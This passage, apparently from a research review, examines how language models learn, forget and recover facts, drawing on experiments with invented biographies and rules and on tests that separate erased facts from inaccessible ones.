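The annotated sentences may have done so little in the tail-patch test because one more example adds little to a fact the model has already learned. Matlin and colleagues distinguish what an example contributed in the past from what another example would add now. Suppose a thousand sentences have raised the probability of an answer from almost 0 to 0.98. The per-fact effect is then close to 1, but one more sentence can add at most 0.02. Faulty influence scores cannot explain the test result, because people can verify that a sentence states a fact without using those scores.

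Two results fit this explanation. TrackStar's top examples entailed the fact less often for the most frequent facts, those with at least 10,000 matching passages, than for moderately frequent ones. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues suggest that the model learned the most frequent facts early, so their gradients had become small by the end of training. The largest model answered about 71% of the test facts correctly, which may have left little room for improvement on many of them. But saturation alone does not explain why TrackStar's examples raised the probability of the same answers by more. Those examples may have strengthened something the model had learned less completely, such as a general preference for the answer.

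Researchers could separate these possibilities by repeating the tail-patch test at earlier checkpoints, including some from before the model could answer. If sentences that state the fact have the larger effect early in training but not later, the final result is mostly due to saturation. If TrackStar's examples have the larger effect throughout, indirect evidence is the more likely explanation. Researchers could also check the scores by retraining a small model twice, once without the highest-scoring passages and once without the same number of passages that state the fact, and comparing how many questions each version can no longer answer.

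## Models trained on invented facts

Researchers struggle to find all the text that supports a real fact, whether they search for names or estimate influence. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, avoided this problem by training BERT from scratch on made-up facts. They illustrate the problem with capital cities. BERT-type models almost always gave consistent answers when asked for a country's capital and for the country a capital belongs to. But Google returned 54,800 results for "Jakarta is the capital of Indonesia" and 1,290 for "Indonesia's capital is Jakarta", so researchers cannot tell from the answers whether a model inferred one sentence from the other or memorised both.

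Inventing the facts also removes confounding. If researchers choose an imaginary person's birthplace at random from 200 cities, fame cannot affect how often the fact appears or how easy it is to guess, and no other text can reveal the answer. A model trained without the supporting text would be right about once in 200 times. In the retention formula, b is then 0.005 and the per-fact effect is almost equal to retention, so researchers don't need to train a second model for comparison. They can also deliberately make inference possible by adding a rule under which some facts follow from others and leaving some of the facts that follow out of the training data.

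### Inferring unseen facts from rules

Kassner and colleagues built a separate corpus for each of six rules, using meaningless strings as names. Half of the relations in each corpus followed the rule and the other half were random. The training data contained all the premises and 90% of the conclusions, and the researchers tested the model on the remaining 10%. The table illustrates each rule in ordinary English.

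| Rule | Example | Correct on unseen conclusions |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry | Barack married Michelle, so Michelle married Barack | 98.40% |
| Equivalence | A bird can fly, so a bird is able to fly | 98.28% |
| Inversion | John loves soccer, so soccer thrills John | 87.21% |
| Implication | A dog is a mammal, so a dog has hair | 80.53% |
| Negation | Jupiter is big, so Jupiter is not small | 20.54% |
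| Composition | Leopards are faster than sheep and sheep are faster than snails, so leopards are faster than snails | 0.01% |

The model never trained on these conclusions, so its correct answers are direct evidence that it can complete a fact that its training text didn't state. Each answer still depended on a premise from training, because the prompt did not repeat that premise.

The symmetry score overstates what the model learned. When Kassner and colleagues reversed facts about the random relations, the model predicted the original subject in nearly 100% of cases, so it had learned to treat every relation as symmetric. They then added relations that clearly were not symmetric, but the model's predictions reflected this for only 14.85% of the test facts. Similar counterexamples reduced the inversion score to 17%. Deleting a fact would therefore have little effect whether a model had learned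 a sound rule or a faulty one that happened to give the right answer. Asking the reversed question about a relation that is not symmetric would distinguish the two.

The model completed 99.98% of the training facts correctly, so poor retention cannot explain its failure on composition. Its score improved, peaking at 76%, when the researchers divided the entities into groups of ten with interchangeable members, so that every vehicle in one group was faster than every vehicle in another. However, the training data still included about 90% of the conclusions, or roughly 90 of the 100 comparisons between two such groups. The model could have completed the missing comparisons by analogy with these, without combining two premises.

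More recent work suggests that learning rules can make a model's knowledge of facts less reliable. *Learning Rules, Memorizing Facts* (2026) trained GPT-type models on invented facts linked by rules, under which pairs of facts implied others. For a given model size, adding more rules made the models hallucinate more, meaning that they gave high probability to false facts. This effect was weaker in larger models.

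### Regular facts and exceptions

Kassner and colleagues also studied memorisation, using a one-layer version of BERT that was too small to store all its training facts. They repeated random facts between 1 and 100 times. The model learned almost none of the facts repeated fewer than 15 times, but about 80% of those repeated 100 times. Since the researchers assigned the frequencies, a fact's prominence cannot explain the difference, as it might in studies of real facts.

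In another corpus, groups of entities shared attributes, much as most primates eat fruit and climb trees. The model learned all the facts that fitted their group's pattern, even though each appeared only once, but only about 80% of the exceptions. When the corpus included ten copies of each exception, the model learned all the exceptions, but its accuracy on the facts that fitted the pattern fell to about 90%. The two kinds of fact evidently competed for the model's limited capacity.

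Kassner and colleagues conclude that a model need not memorise that pigeons can fly if its training data includes several other birds that can. This is plausible, but every fact they tested in this experiment was also in the training data, which omitted a random half of the facts that fitted each pattern. A model that had learned only the pattern would rank the omitted facts as highly as the stated ones. It would therefore get about half of the tested facts right, assuming that the researchers scored it as they did in the rule experiments. The perfect score suggests that the model had also memorised which facts were in its training data. Testing it on the omitted facts would show whether it had also learned the pattern.

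### Memorised text that does not help with questions

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, created 100,000 imaginary people, each with a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of work. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on short biographies, then trained them further on questions and answers about half of the people. Finally, they asked the same questions about the other half. The results depended heavily on how the biographies presented the facts:

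| Biographies of each person | Questions answered correctly |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in the same order for everyone | 9.7% |
| One, with the sentences shuffled | 4.4% |
| Five in different wordings, with the facts in the same order | 41% |
| The same sentences in five different orders | 70% |
| Five in different wordings and orders | 96.6% |

With one biography per person, the model predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy when given the preceding text, but it answered only 9.7% of the questions correctly. Most of that score came from two sources. The model correctly answered 33% of the questions about birth dates, which always came straight after the name in the biographies, and this contributes 5.5 points to the average over six questions. Always giving New York as the city of work would contribute another 2.3 points.

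To find out why the other answers were wrong, Allen-Zhu and Li trained a simple classifier to read facts from the network's internal state as it processed a biography. For the model trained on one biography per person, the classifier identified the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name, when its accuracy jumped to almost 100%. The model had apparently linked the employer to all the preceding text, including the university and field of study, rather than to the person. For the model trained on five varied and shuffled biographies per person, the classifier identified all six facts almost perfectly soon after the person's name.

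Forgetting during the further training probably doesn't explain the low scores, because a method that changes far fewer weights improved them only slightly. A larger model and more passes through the biographies did not help either. Zhang and colleagues' measure tests models on the text itself, so these biographies would presumably count as strongly memorised, even though training on each fact would have almost no effect on the model's answers to the questions.

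That effect also depends on text about other people. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities" to the training data, with five varied biographies each, and used practice questions only about them. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed. Adding Wikipedia and books instead did not have this benefit. The researchers had assigned the facts at random, so the celebrities' biographies could not contain the answers about the original people and must have led the model to store facts in a more usable way. This supports Park and colleagues' suggestion that a factual answer may depend on text that shares only its form with the supporting text.

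Mixing the practice questions into the training data from the start also helped, giving 86.6% accuracy with a single biography per person. A BERT-type model did poorly even with varied biographies, unless the answer was one word or several independent words. The model could predict a hidden "Bellevue" from the state abbreviation "WA" beside it without using the person's name. Li and colleagues likewise found that BERT relies heavily on neighbouring words.

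### A fact that other facts make redundant

Five of the six facts in these biographies are independent, but a person's employer determines the city where they work. For example, Anya Briar Forger works in Menlo Park because her employer is Meta Platforms. There are 263 employers, with an average of about 380 employees each. If researchers deleted every sentence that gives Anya's city of work, a model could still infer the city by recalling her employer and learning from her colleagues' biographies that Meta's employees work in Menlo Park.

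Suppose a model retains each fact about Anya with probability 0.9, always makes this inference when it recalls her employer, and otherwise answers New York. The table shows the effect of deleting different sentences about her.

| Facts deleted | Correct with the sentences | Correct without them | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth city | 0.90 | 0.005 | 0.90 |
| City of work | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.09 |
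| City of work and employer | 0.99 | 0 | 0.99 |

The model retains Anya's birth city and city of work equally well, but deleting the birth city has ten times the effect of deleting the city of work alone.

A real model may not make the inference so reliably. In one of Allen-Zhu and Li's models, trained on five wordings in a fixed order with the full name in every sentence, the classifier could identify the first token of the employer in 98.1% of cases soon after the person's name, but the city of work in only 58.8%. The figure for the city rose to 99.9% once the text had mentioned the employer. The model could evidently infer the city from an employer named in the text, but less reliably when it had to recall the employer, which resembles BERT's failure on composition. A fact can therefore be redundant in the training data while the model still depends on it. Measuring this would require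 deleting the sentences and retraining, which Allen-Zhu and Li did not do.

### The plateau before a model learns any facts

In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) removed this link between employer and city, so that no fact in their biographies followed from another. They wrote 25 sentence patterns for each kind of fact. For every person, they used 20 patterns in training and kept five for testing, so that a model could not succeed by reciting a memorised sentence.

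They also calculated the lowest average loss a model could reach without learning anything about any individual. If there are 800 equally likely birthplaces, such a model gives each a probability of 1/800, and its loss is the natural logarithm of 800, or about 6.7 nats. A model with a lower average loss on birthplaces must have learned something about particular people, not just how common each birthplace is.

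Their main model had 44 million parameters and trained on 64,000 people, with about 32 biographies of each. It learned in three stages:

- The model quickly learned which answers were possible for each kind of fact and reached the baseline.
- Its performance then stayed at the baseline for a long time. This plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people.
- The model began to learn which facts belonged to which person, and its accuracy rose.

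During the plateau, the model was gradually learning to use the person's name through changes in its attention patterns, which determine how much it uses each earlier token when making a prediction. To test whether this mattered, Zucchet and colleagues trained a new model from scratch, but gave it the attention patterns of a model that had already passed the plateau. The new model learned the facts without a plateau. This is good evidence that the delay came from learning how to look up facts, and it may partly explain why the celebrities helped in Allen-Zhu and Li's experiment.

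A biography that the model reads during the plateau may therefore help it learn about people in general without teaching it lasting facts about its subject. Removing one person's early biographies would probably make little difference, because other people's biographies would serve the same purpose. This small effect would look like forgetting to a researcher who tested only the finished model.

Showing some people more often than others during training shortened the plateau. The researchers sampled the person in position i of a list with probability proportional to 1/i^α, so α = 0 makes everyone equally common and higher values favour the people at the top. The plateau was shortest with α between 0.6 and 0.8. But models then took longer to learn about the rarer people, so equal frequencies worked better after the plateau.

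To combine the advantages, the researchers trained a model on a subset of people first and then on everyone. With 128,000 people, it reached 94.92% accuracy. To check whether the gain came only from having fewer people to learn, they trained another model on just 83,000 people. Its accuracy was 97.72% on those people, which would be 63.26% over the full population.

### Adding new people to a trained model

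When Zucchet and colleagues continued training a finished model only on biographies of new people, its performance on the original people collapsed within a few hundred steps, when it had still learned very little about the new ones. Adding more new people made the loss worse, and mixing in biographies of the original people prevented only part of it.

Further training does not always cause this collapse. In another experiment, Zucchet and colleagues trained a model on 8,000 frequent people and 120,000 rare ones, then continued training on the rare ones. Accuracy on the rare people rose from about 50% to nearly 70%, without the rapid loss of performance. The collapse seems to come from learning about unfamiliar people. Attention patterns stayed stable during the collapse, and a much simpler network without attention showed the same behaviour. They therefore think that new associations corrupt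 the old ones in the layers that store them.

This is a clear case of the first explanation for a small effect, because a model that has forgotten these facts cannot infer the answers. But the collapse was faster than the forgetting that Chang and colleagues observed when they inserted invented passages into real pretraining. Zucchet and colleagues attribute the difference to the more abrupt change in their own training text. Even when its loss was close to the baseline, the model still answered some questions about the original people correctly, so it had not forgotten everything.

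Saynova and colleagues found that models give confident answers about invented people. Zucchet and colleagues' model began giving confident wrong answers about people it had never read about as soon as it started learning about the people in its training data. It was more confident about familiar people on average, so its confidence is still some indication of whether it has read about a person.

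### Learning a fact separately from its context

Allen-Zhu and Li varied the wording of biographies but did not test whether the model had learned the patterns of the surrounding text. In *Facts in Stats*, Behnia, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2025) studied how models learn both the facts and the surrounding patterns, using much simpler data. Each of their 100 facts is a pair of tokens, and a model that reads the first should later produce the second. The other tokens come from a Markov chain, a random process in which each token depends on the one before it. A context consists of one such chain and fixed positions for the two fact tokens.

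Each fact appeared in one to nine of the ten contexts during training. All facts appeared about equally often overall, as did all contexts, so the experiment changed only which facts the model saw in which contexts. The researchers then tested each fact in contexts where the model had never seen it. The table shows the results for facts that had appeared in only one or two contexts.

| Difference between contexts | Completing the fact in a new context | Continuing the background pattern |
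|---|---|---|
| Background pattern only | Succeeds after a slight delay | Gets worse with long training |
| Positions of the fact only | Fails | Succeeds |
| Both | Fails | Gets worse with long training |

In familiar contexts, the models eventually learned everything perfectly, so a test that used only those contexts would miss the failures, just as reciting a biography did not reveal whether a model could answer questions. When only the background differed, the models probably learned to treat each fact as a sign of the pattern that usually surrounded it. This would explain why they continued the wrong pattern in a new context.

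More varied contexts slowed learning at first. After about 3,000 training steps, facts that had appeared in an intermediate number of contexts did best. By 16,000 steps, facts with the most varied contexts had caught up. Where the positions differed, those with the least varied contexts never recovered.

The scoring may exaggerate the failures, because Behnia and colleagues counted an answer as wrong if it contained any other fact token alongside the correct one. Some apparent failures of recall could therefore be failures to place the tokens properly. But misplaced tokens cannot explain the whole failure. When the researchers gave a new model the attention patterns of a better model, trained on varied contexts, it placed the tokens almost perfectly but still failed to recall the facts. Recall improved when it also received the better model's output layer, which converts internal states into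 token probabilities.

### Redundancy, noise and scale

Real facts are much more closely related to one another than these invented ones. Experiments with independent facts can measure retention precisely, but not how often a model would still answer correctly after losing the text that supports a real fact. Kassner and colleagues did include a rule in each corpus, but only one. They note that the additional patterns in natural text may make rules easier to learn, so their results may understate how much models generalise.

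The invented texts are also unusually clear and repetitive. Zucchet and colleagues repeated the full name in every sentence, and Allen-Zhu and Li exposed their main model to the biographies 540 times. In a web corpus, a rare fact may appear only a few times, sometimes with errors. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) introduced some inconsistency by continuing a model's pretraining on biographies of 2,000 invented people, half of whom had conflicting information about their university or employer.

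A later part of Allen-Zhu and Li's series, *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that models store less when a smaller proportion of their training text is useful. Adding the source website's name, such as wikipedia.org, to each text allowed models to store significantly more. Models therefore probably retain more from the clean text used in experiments than from the same number of exposures in ordinary web text.

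The same work estimates that a model can store about two bits of factual knowledge per parameter, so a model with 7 billion parameters could hold more than all the knowledge in English Wikipedia and textbooks combined. The competition between regular facts and exceptions that Kassner and colleagues found in a tiny model may therefore matter less in a large one, although web corpora contain far more than an encyclopedia. Failures caused by too little variety seem to depend less on model size. Allen-Zhu and Li found similar results with a billion parameters and facts about 20 million people. Behnia and colleagues' ten-layer models learned faster than smaller ones but still could not recall the least varied facts in new contexts.

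## Whether a fact the model no longer states is lost or only inaccessible

Some of Allen-Zhu and Li's models could complete a person's biography but answered few questions about that person correctly. A wrong answer is therefore weak evidence that a fact is missing from a model's weights. If a model answers correctly at one checkpoint and wrongly at a later one, the training in between may have erased the fact or changed something else required to state it. The difference matters to a developer who has tried to remove a private fact, because a fact that is only inaccessible may return with a new prompt or more training.

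### Tests for erased and inaccessible facts

The table lists the main tests and what each result can show.

| Test | If the fact appears | If it does not appear |
|---|---|---|
| Ask with other prompts | The model can still produce the fact, unless the prompt gave it away | Very little, since an untried prompt might work |
| Train a classifier to recognise correct answers from the model's internal states | The states contain information about the fact, which the model may or may not use | The information is missing, or this classifier cannot read it |
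| Train the model on the fact again | Some trace remained, if the model learns it faster than comparable new facts | Any trace is too weak to speed up learning |
| Train the model on different facts | The model still had the fact, if the different facts do not imply it | The fact is gone, or this training does not restore access |
| Undo part of a weight update | That part of the update had hidden the fact without erasing it | The fact is gone, or another part of the update is hiding it |

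If a test fails to recover a fact, that doesn't prove the fact has been erased, because a different test might have found it. A test that does recover the fact is informative only if it didn't supply the fact itself. A prompt can contain clues, a classifier can learn answers from its own training examples, and retraining a model on a fact teaches it that fact.

The usual control for relearning is a set of new facts of the same kind. If a model needs 20 steps to relearn the old facts and 50 to learn the new ones, it has saved 60% of the training (1 − 20/50). A stricter control is to divide the forgotten facts at random, retrain the model on one half and test it on the other. If the facts are independent, retraining on the first half cannot have taught the model the second.

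Several earlier experiments restored answers that models had stopped giving. *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic* (Palit, Draye and colleagues, 2026) cites cases in which a different prompt or a few old examples were enough. Matlin and colleagues cite evidence that behaviour suppressed by unlearning (training meant to remove knowledge) can return after training on independent facts. *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* (O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues, 2026) describes a study of models whose facts other researchers had changed by editing the weights. Masking less than 10% of the edited weights reversed more than 70% of the edits in a test set.

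### Answers that a model recognises but does not give

A model may also fail to state a fact that it has never been able to state. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for such hidden knowledge in three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. They used about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they drew 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct answer if it was not among them. They then scored all the answers and calculated

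K = pairs in which the correct answer has the higher score / all pairs of a correct and an incorrect answer

In one example, Gekhman and colleagues asked a model which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. The candidates included two correct answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four incorrect ones, such as "BMW", which makes an engine called the B58. These form eight pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer. When the researchers scored each answer by the probability that the model would generate it, the correct answer scored higher in three pairs. When they asked the model whether each answer was true and used the probability of "True" as the score, the correct answer scored higher in five. A simple classifier that used the model's internal states ranked all eight pairs correctly.

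The classifier had a higher average K than any score based on the model's output, for every model and every kind of question. Its relative advantage averaged 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama 3 8B to 57% for Gemma 2 9B. For 9% of the questions, the classifier ranked the correct answer above every incorrect one, although the model never generated that answer in 1,000 attempts.

Gekhman and colleagues took several precautions against teaching the classifier the facts:

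- They removed the test questions from its training data. For marriages, they also made sure that the subject of a training question was not the answer to a test question, or the reverse.
- They chose relations with many possible answers, which are hard to guess.
- They trained it on questions that the model already answered correctly, so that it would learn how the model represents a correct answer.
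- They compared answers to the same question, so the classifier could not succeed just by recognising which questions were easy.

These controls make it unlikely that the classifier learned the test facts during its own training, but it may have used other cues. Its correct training examples were the model's preferred answers, in exactly the dataset's form, while its incorrect examples came from much more random sampling. It may therefore have learned to rank standard forms of names higher, and the correct answers that the researchers added also had the dataset's standard form. A useful control would add a false answer in the same form, such as the manufacturer of a different bus, and check that the classifier ranks it low.

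Some manufacturers may also have been guessable from the names in the questions. The researchers removed questions that contained the full correct answer, but the Volvo question remained because its listed answer was "Volvo Buses". Poerner and colleagues had found that most of LAMA's questions about manufacturers contained the answer. Results that exclude questions with such overlaps would show how much of the advantage comes from the names.

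Hidden knowledge is hard to use if the model never generates the right answer. The models' top answers were correct for 21.2% of the questions. Choosing the answer that the classifier scored highest among the 1,000 samples raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy reached 32.0% when the researchers added correct answers that were missing from the samples, but a user who does not know the answer cannot do this.

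### Storage and recall in larger models

Developers of the most capable models rarely publish the weights, so outside researchers have to use prompts to test whether a model has encoded a fact. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* does this for 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3, with 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. The paper tests encoding by giving the model the Wikipedia text that precedes the fact, typically about 100 words, and asking it to continue the text or answer a question. It tests recall by asking about the fact without this text, with two questions about its object and two about its subject.

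By this measure, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95% to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25% to 33% of them without first generating intermediate reasoning. Obscure facts were encoded only a few percentage points less often than popular ones, but the gap in recall often exceeded 25 points. The researchers conclude that access now limits the accuracy of such models more than storage does.

However, the two criteria are not equally strict. A model passes the encoding test if it gives mostly correct answers in either of two tasks, but it has to do so for all four questions to pass the recall test. Suppose a model has a 95% chance of passing any single task about a popular fact and an 85% chance for an obscure one, and that the results are independent. Its scores would be:

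| | Encoded: passes at least one of two | Recalled: passes all four |
|---|---|---|
| Popular facts | 99.8% | 81.5% |
| Obscure facts | 97.8% | 52.2% |

For this imaginary model, recall is no harder than completing the original text, yet its scores follow a pattern like the reported one. In real models, results for the same fact are probably correlated, which would make the artificial gap smaller. Comparing success rates on single tasks would measure the difference between storage and recall more fairly.

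The evidence from reversed questions avoids this problem because the criterion is the same for both directions. Models were worse at naming the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk club than at naming the club where Oasis played its first gig. But with multiple-choice questions, they were no worse at recognising the answer in the reversed direction. This is good evidence that some of the failures occur because the model cannot access a fact it still stores.

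When models reasoned before answering, they correctly answered 40% to 65% of the questions about facts they had encoded but could not recall directly. They may have inferred some of these answers from other facts rather than recalled them. Few facts were both unencoded and answered correctly after reasoning. But the strongest models had failed to encode only 2% to 5% of the facts, so such cases would be rare even if models often inferred the answers. The share of unencoded facts that a model gets right after reasoning would better indicate how often it infers.

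### Twenty facts written one after another

To study forgetting more directly, O'Neill and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, an open model with four billion parameters, on twenty invented facts, merging the changes from each fact into the model's weights before training on the next. One fact was that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. The training data for each fact was either one statement, repeated in two formats, or 24 varied examples that restated the fact, asked about it or drew a consequence from it.

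After training on the twentieth fact, the model correctly answered only 1% of questions about the first nineteen if the training used repeated statements, and 46% if it used varied examples. With a second set of facts, the figures were 2.9% and 36.8%. The questions were new, and some required the model to apply a fact, such as by working out how to turn solid Zorvathine into a liquid.

Training on the varied examples might have stored each fact more securely, or it might have done less damage to earlier facts. To separate these explanations, O'Neill and colleagues trained the model on one original fact and then ten later ones, varying the type of training for both the original fact and the later ones. The table gives accuracy on the original fact afterwards, averaged over 24 original facts and three runs.

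| Training on the original fact | Later facts as repeated statements | Later facts as varied examples |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated statements | 9.0% | 47.8% |
| Varied examples | 7.8% | 44.2% |

The training on later facts made a difference of about 38 percentage points, while the training on the original fact made almost none. So how much a model forgets can depend much more on what it learns next than on how it learned the fact. Part of the reason may be that repeated statements changed the weights more, which O'Neill and colleagues did not control for.

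They then looked for traces of forgotten facts. In three runs with repeated statements, the model failed every question about a fact in 54 cases, yet a median of 69% of the gain in the original statement's log-probability remained. Of the model's 327 wrong responses, 225 (68.8%) contained content from a fact it had learned later, which would be expected if later facts were blocking access to earlier ones.

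The corresponding figure for varied examples was 1%, but it comes from only three forgotten facts. At the same rate of about six responses per fact, three facts would give about 18 responses, so one response would be more than 5% of the total. The 1% may therefore have been calculated differently, and it is too uncertain to support a comparison between the two kinds of training.

The remaining log-probability is also weaker evidence of storage than it seems. The later facts were also invented statements in the same two formats, so training on them may have made all such statements more probable. O'Neill and colleagues could check this by measuring the change in log-probability for invented statements never used in training, as Lesci and colleagues did with held-out texts.

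Alternatively, the training may have damaged the model's general ability to answer questions. When O'Neill and colleagues put each of the twenty facts in the prompt, the model correctly answered 77.4% of the questions that required it to apply the fact or combine it with other knowledge, so it could still use a fact it was given. But its score on a set of general tasks had fallen from 81.0% to 62.3%. Both tests used models trained on varied examples, so they do not rule out greater damage in the models trained on repeated statements, where nearly all the complete failures occurred. O'Neill and colleagues acknowledge that they did not show the forgotten facts could be recovered.

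### Old facts that return without retraining

Palit and colleagues recovered forgotten facts, and in some of their experiments the facts returned by themselves. They trained a small language model on facts about 4,000 invented people, split equally into groups A and B. For each kind of fact, such as birthplace or employer, they randomly divided the possible answers into two halves, one for each group. They then trained the model only on facts about 500 new people, whose answers all came from group B's half.

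Recall of group A's facts first collapsed to 12%. It then partly recovered as the model learned about the new people, although the model saw no more text about group A, and finally declined slowly. Recall of group B's facts barely changed at first. When the new people had answers from both halves, recall for both groups declined slowly without collapsing first.

Even at the lowest point, the correct answer still ranked first among the answers in its own half for 86% of group A's facts. Suppose the model gives Boston, the correct answer, a score of 5, Chicago from the same half a 3, and Denver from the other half a 2. If training adds 4 to every answer in Denver's half, the model will answer Denver. But Boston still ranks above Chicago, and subtracting the 4 makes Boston the top answer again.

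The researchers explained this behaviour with a minimal model, a network with two layers of weights. It represents each fact by a list of numbers that combines a part μ, which all facts share, with a part e, which belongs to that fact alone. If training changes the first layer's weights by ΔW, the internal state for an old fact changes by

√α × ΔW μ + √(1 − α) × ΔW e

where α, between 0 and 1, determines how much the facts have in common. The first term is a common shift that moves the states for all facts in the same direction. The second is a drift that is different for each fact.

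When all the new answers come from one half, the common shift grows quickly and favours that half. It later shrinks because the network rescales every internal state to the same length, so a larger common shift makes the specific part of the state smaller. At first, a smaller specific part helps the network predict the new answers, because its specific information about the new facts is wrong. Once the network has learned the new facts, the common shift hinders its predictions, and further training reduces the shift for old and new facts alike. Without this rescaling, the old facts never recovered.

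The fact-specific drift keeps accumulating and causes the slow decline. When the minimal model got an old fact wrong, it was twice as likely to give the answer for the most similar new fact as the answer for a random new fact.

Removing the common shift from the minimal model raised accuracy at the lowest point from 17% to 100%. After about 1,000 steps, it raised accuracy only from 55% to 91%, so some of the loss by then came from the drift. In the small language model, subtracting the average change in answer scores over group A's facts about the same attribute eliminated the collapse. This average contains no information about which answer belongs to which person, so subtracting it cannot have taught the model the facts.

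Retraining on some old facts also protected others in the minimal model. When 16 of the 128 old facts were mixed into the new training data, accuracy on the remaining old facts fell to 50% at its lowest point, rather than 17%. The answers were random, so the 16 facts contained no information about the rest. By the end of training, the benefit was only 8 points, with accuracy at 62% rather than 54%, because the old facts in the mixture did little to stop the drift.

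### Removing part of the update in OLMo 2

The facts in a pretrained model are not neatly divided into two halves, so Palit and colleagues ran a similar test on OLMo 2 1B. They used 422 real facts, and the model initially answered 87% of them correctly. In one experiment, they trained it on invented people with randomly assigned employers, cities, countries and languages. In another, they trained it on real products whose manufacturers it did not know. None of the new answers began with the same token as an old one.

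Accuracy on the old facts first rose to about 93%, although the model was not training on them. Before this training, the model had given 54 wrong answers. In 47 of these cases, it already ranked the correct answer above the other possible answers, but ranked a continuation that was not an answer higher still. Every fact it newly got right was one of these 47. The new documents had evidently made the model more likely to state an answer, rather than teaching it which answer was correct.

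Accuracy then fell. To test whether the model still had the facts, the researchers took the change in each weight matrix since the start of this training and removed the strongest single direction from it. That direction accounted for about 15% of the change's squared size. As a control, they removed a random direction of the same size. The table gives the results for the two experiments.

| New facts | Training step | Old facts, unedited | Old facts, strongest direction removed | Old facts, random direction removed | New facts, unedited | New facts, strongest direction removed |
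|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28% | 77% | 28% | 3% | 1% |
| Invented people | 400 | 38% | 70% | 38% | 90% | 40% |
| Real products | 80 | 73% | 88% | 73% | 46% | 25% |
| Real products | 400 | 55% | 79% | 55% | 100% | 66% |

This is strong evidence that the model still had many of the facts. The researchers calculated the direction from the change in the weights, without using the old facts, so removing it could not have taught the model those facts. The random control rules out that any change of the same size would have helped.

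The edit also lowered accuracy on the new facts, so it might only have returned the model to an earlier stage of training. To check this, the researchers compared edited and unedited models with the same accuracy on the new facts. For the products, when both models had 34% accuracy on the new facts, the edited model answered 88% of the old questions correctly and the unedited one 73%.

Without the edit, accuracy on the old facts partly recovered after training on invented people but never after training on products. Palit and colleagues think this is because a product's type gives a clue to its manufacturer, so the common shift remains useful for predicting the new answers. The two sets of new facts also differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model. At step 400, accuracy in the edited models was still 8 to 17 points below its starting level. The models may have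 lost the facts they still got wrong, or other parts of the update may have kept those facts inaccessible.

The same test could help settle the question O'Neill and colleagues left open. If removing the strongest direction from the changes made by training on later facts brought back earlier answers, that would be much better evidence that access is blocked than the remaining log-probability is.

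### Models with no spare capacity

Some forgetting seems to happen because the model runs out of capacity. A model that has already used most of its capacity can learn something new only by overwriting what it has stored. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, tested this with a 6-million-parameter model, which can store only about 1.5 to 3 megabytes at the usual estimate of 2 to 4 bits per parameter. They trained one copy on 20 tokens per parameter and another on 17,000, and then trained both on Spanish.

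To limit forgetting, the researchers used a form of replay in which the model generated text before the Spanish training and was then penalised for changes in its predictions on that text. With this penalty, the copy with little earlier training improved at Spanish without getting worse at English, but the heavily trained copy could improve at one language only by getting worse at the other. With a penalty strong enough to protect their English, similar models failed to reach the target for Spanish.

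A further result makes it unlikely that the heavily trained copy had merely lost access to its English. The researchers trained small models from scratch on mixtures of English and Spanish until they stopped improving. None did well on both languages, even though the models learned them together, so later training could not have made either one inaccessible. The researchers also trained models of different sizes until all of them predicted the original text equally well. The larger models then forgot less, as expected if they had more unused capacity.

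Replay prevented most forgetting in models with spare capacity, and all forgetting in a model trained on four simple tasks in succession, such as adding and sorting digits. These results do not show whether a fact forgotten without replay is lost or only inaccessible, because replay was used to prevent forgetting, not to recover facts afterwards. The capacity experiments also measure how well a model predicts text, which depends on grammar, vocabulary and style as well as facts, so they do not count individual facts.

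It is therefore unclear how often a full model erases particular facts. Marek and colleagues note that developers train some small models on up to 60,000 tokens per parameter to make them cheaper to use, so models in practice may well run short of capacity. Researchers could test this by teaching the same invented facts to a heavily trained model and a lightly trained one, then training both on new facts until they stop answering questions about the old ones. They would then remove the common part of the update. If the old facts returned only in the lightly trained model, the heavily trained one would probably have overwritten them.

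## Whether models use stored facts in other tasks and inferences

A model can state two facts correctly and still fail a question that requires both. For example, it may answer that Copperton is the capital of Andoria, an invented country, and that Copperton is famous for its lions, yet be unable to say which animal Andoria's capital is famous for. Factual probes would miss this failure because they test only recall. To find out whether a fact affects a model's other answers, researchers also need tasks that require the model to use the fact.

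### A task built from facts the model already knows

A model may fail such a test because it lacks the fact or because it does not apply it. Kazemnejad, Rezagholizadeh and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Knowledge Acquisition-Utilization Gap in Pretrained Language Models*, tried to separate these causes in three steps:

- They tested each model on LAMA's 34,000 facts and kept the ones it answered correctly. Instead of a worded question, they used a soft prompt, a set of numbers trained to bring out the answers for one relation.
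- They turned each remaining fact into a search task. Asked where Barack Obama graduated, the model had to rank a sentence naming Harvard above sentences that gave another university, another graduate or another relation.
- They trained the model to do this with 60% of its own facts and tested it on the other 40%.

Each model had already reproduced every fact it needed, and the training and test questions covered the same relations, so a model that applied all its facts should have scored close to 100%. BERT, RoBERTa and two GPT-type models, GPT-Neo and OPT, scored well below that. RoBERTa reproduced more facts than GPT-Neo but could not use more of them.

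The researchers calculated the share of facts a model could use by multiplying the share it could state by its accuracy on the search task. The smallest OPT model, with 125 million parameters, could state 34% of the facts, but only the model with 13 billion parameters, about a hundred times larger, could use that many. Larger models could state more of the facts, but the share they could state and not use stayed about the same.

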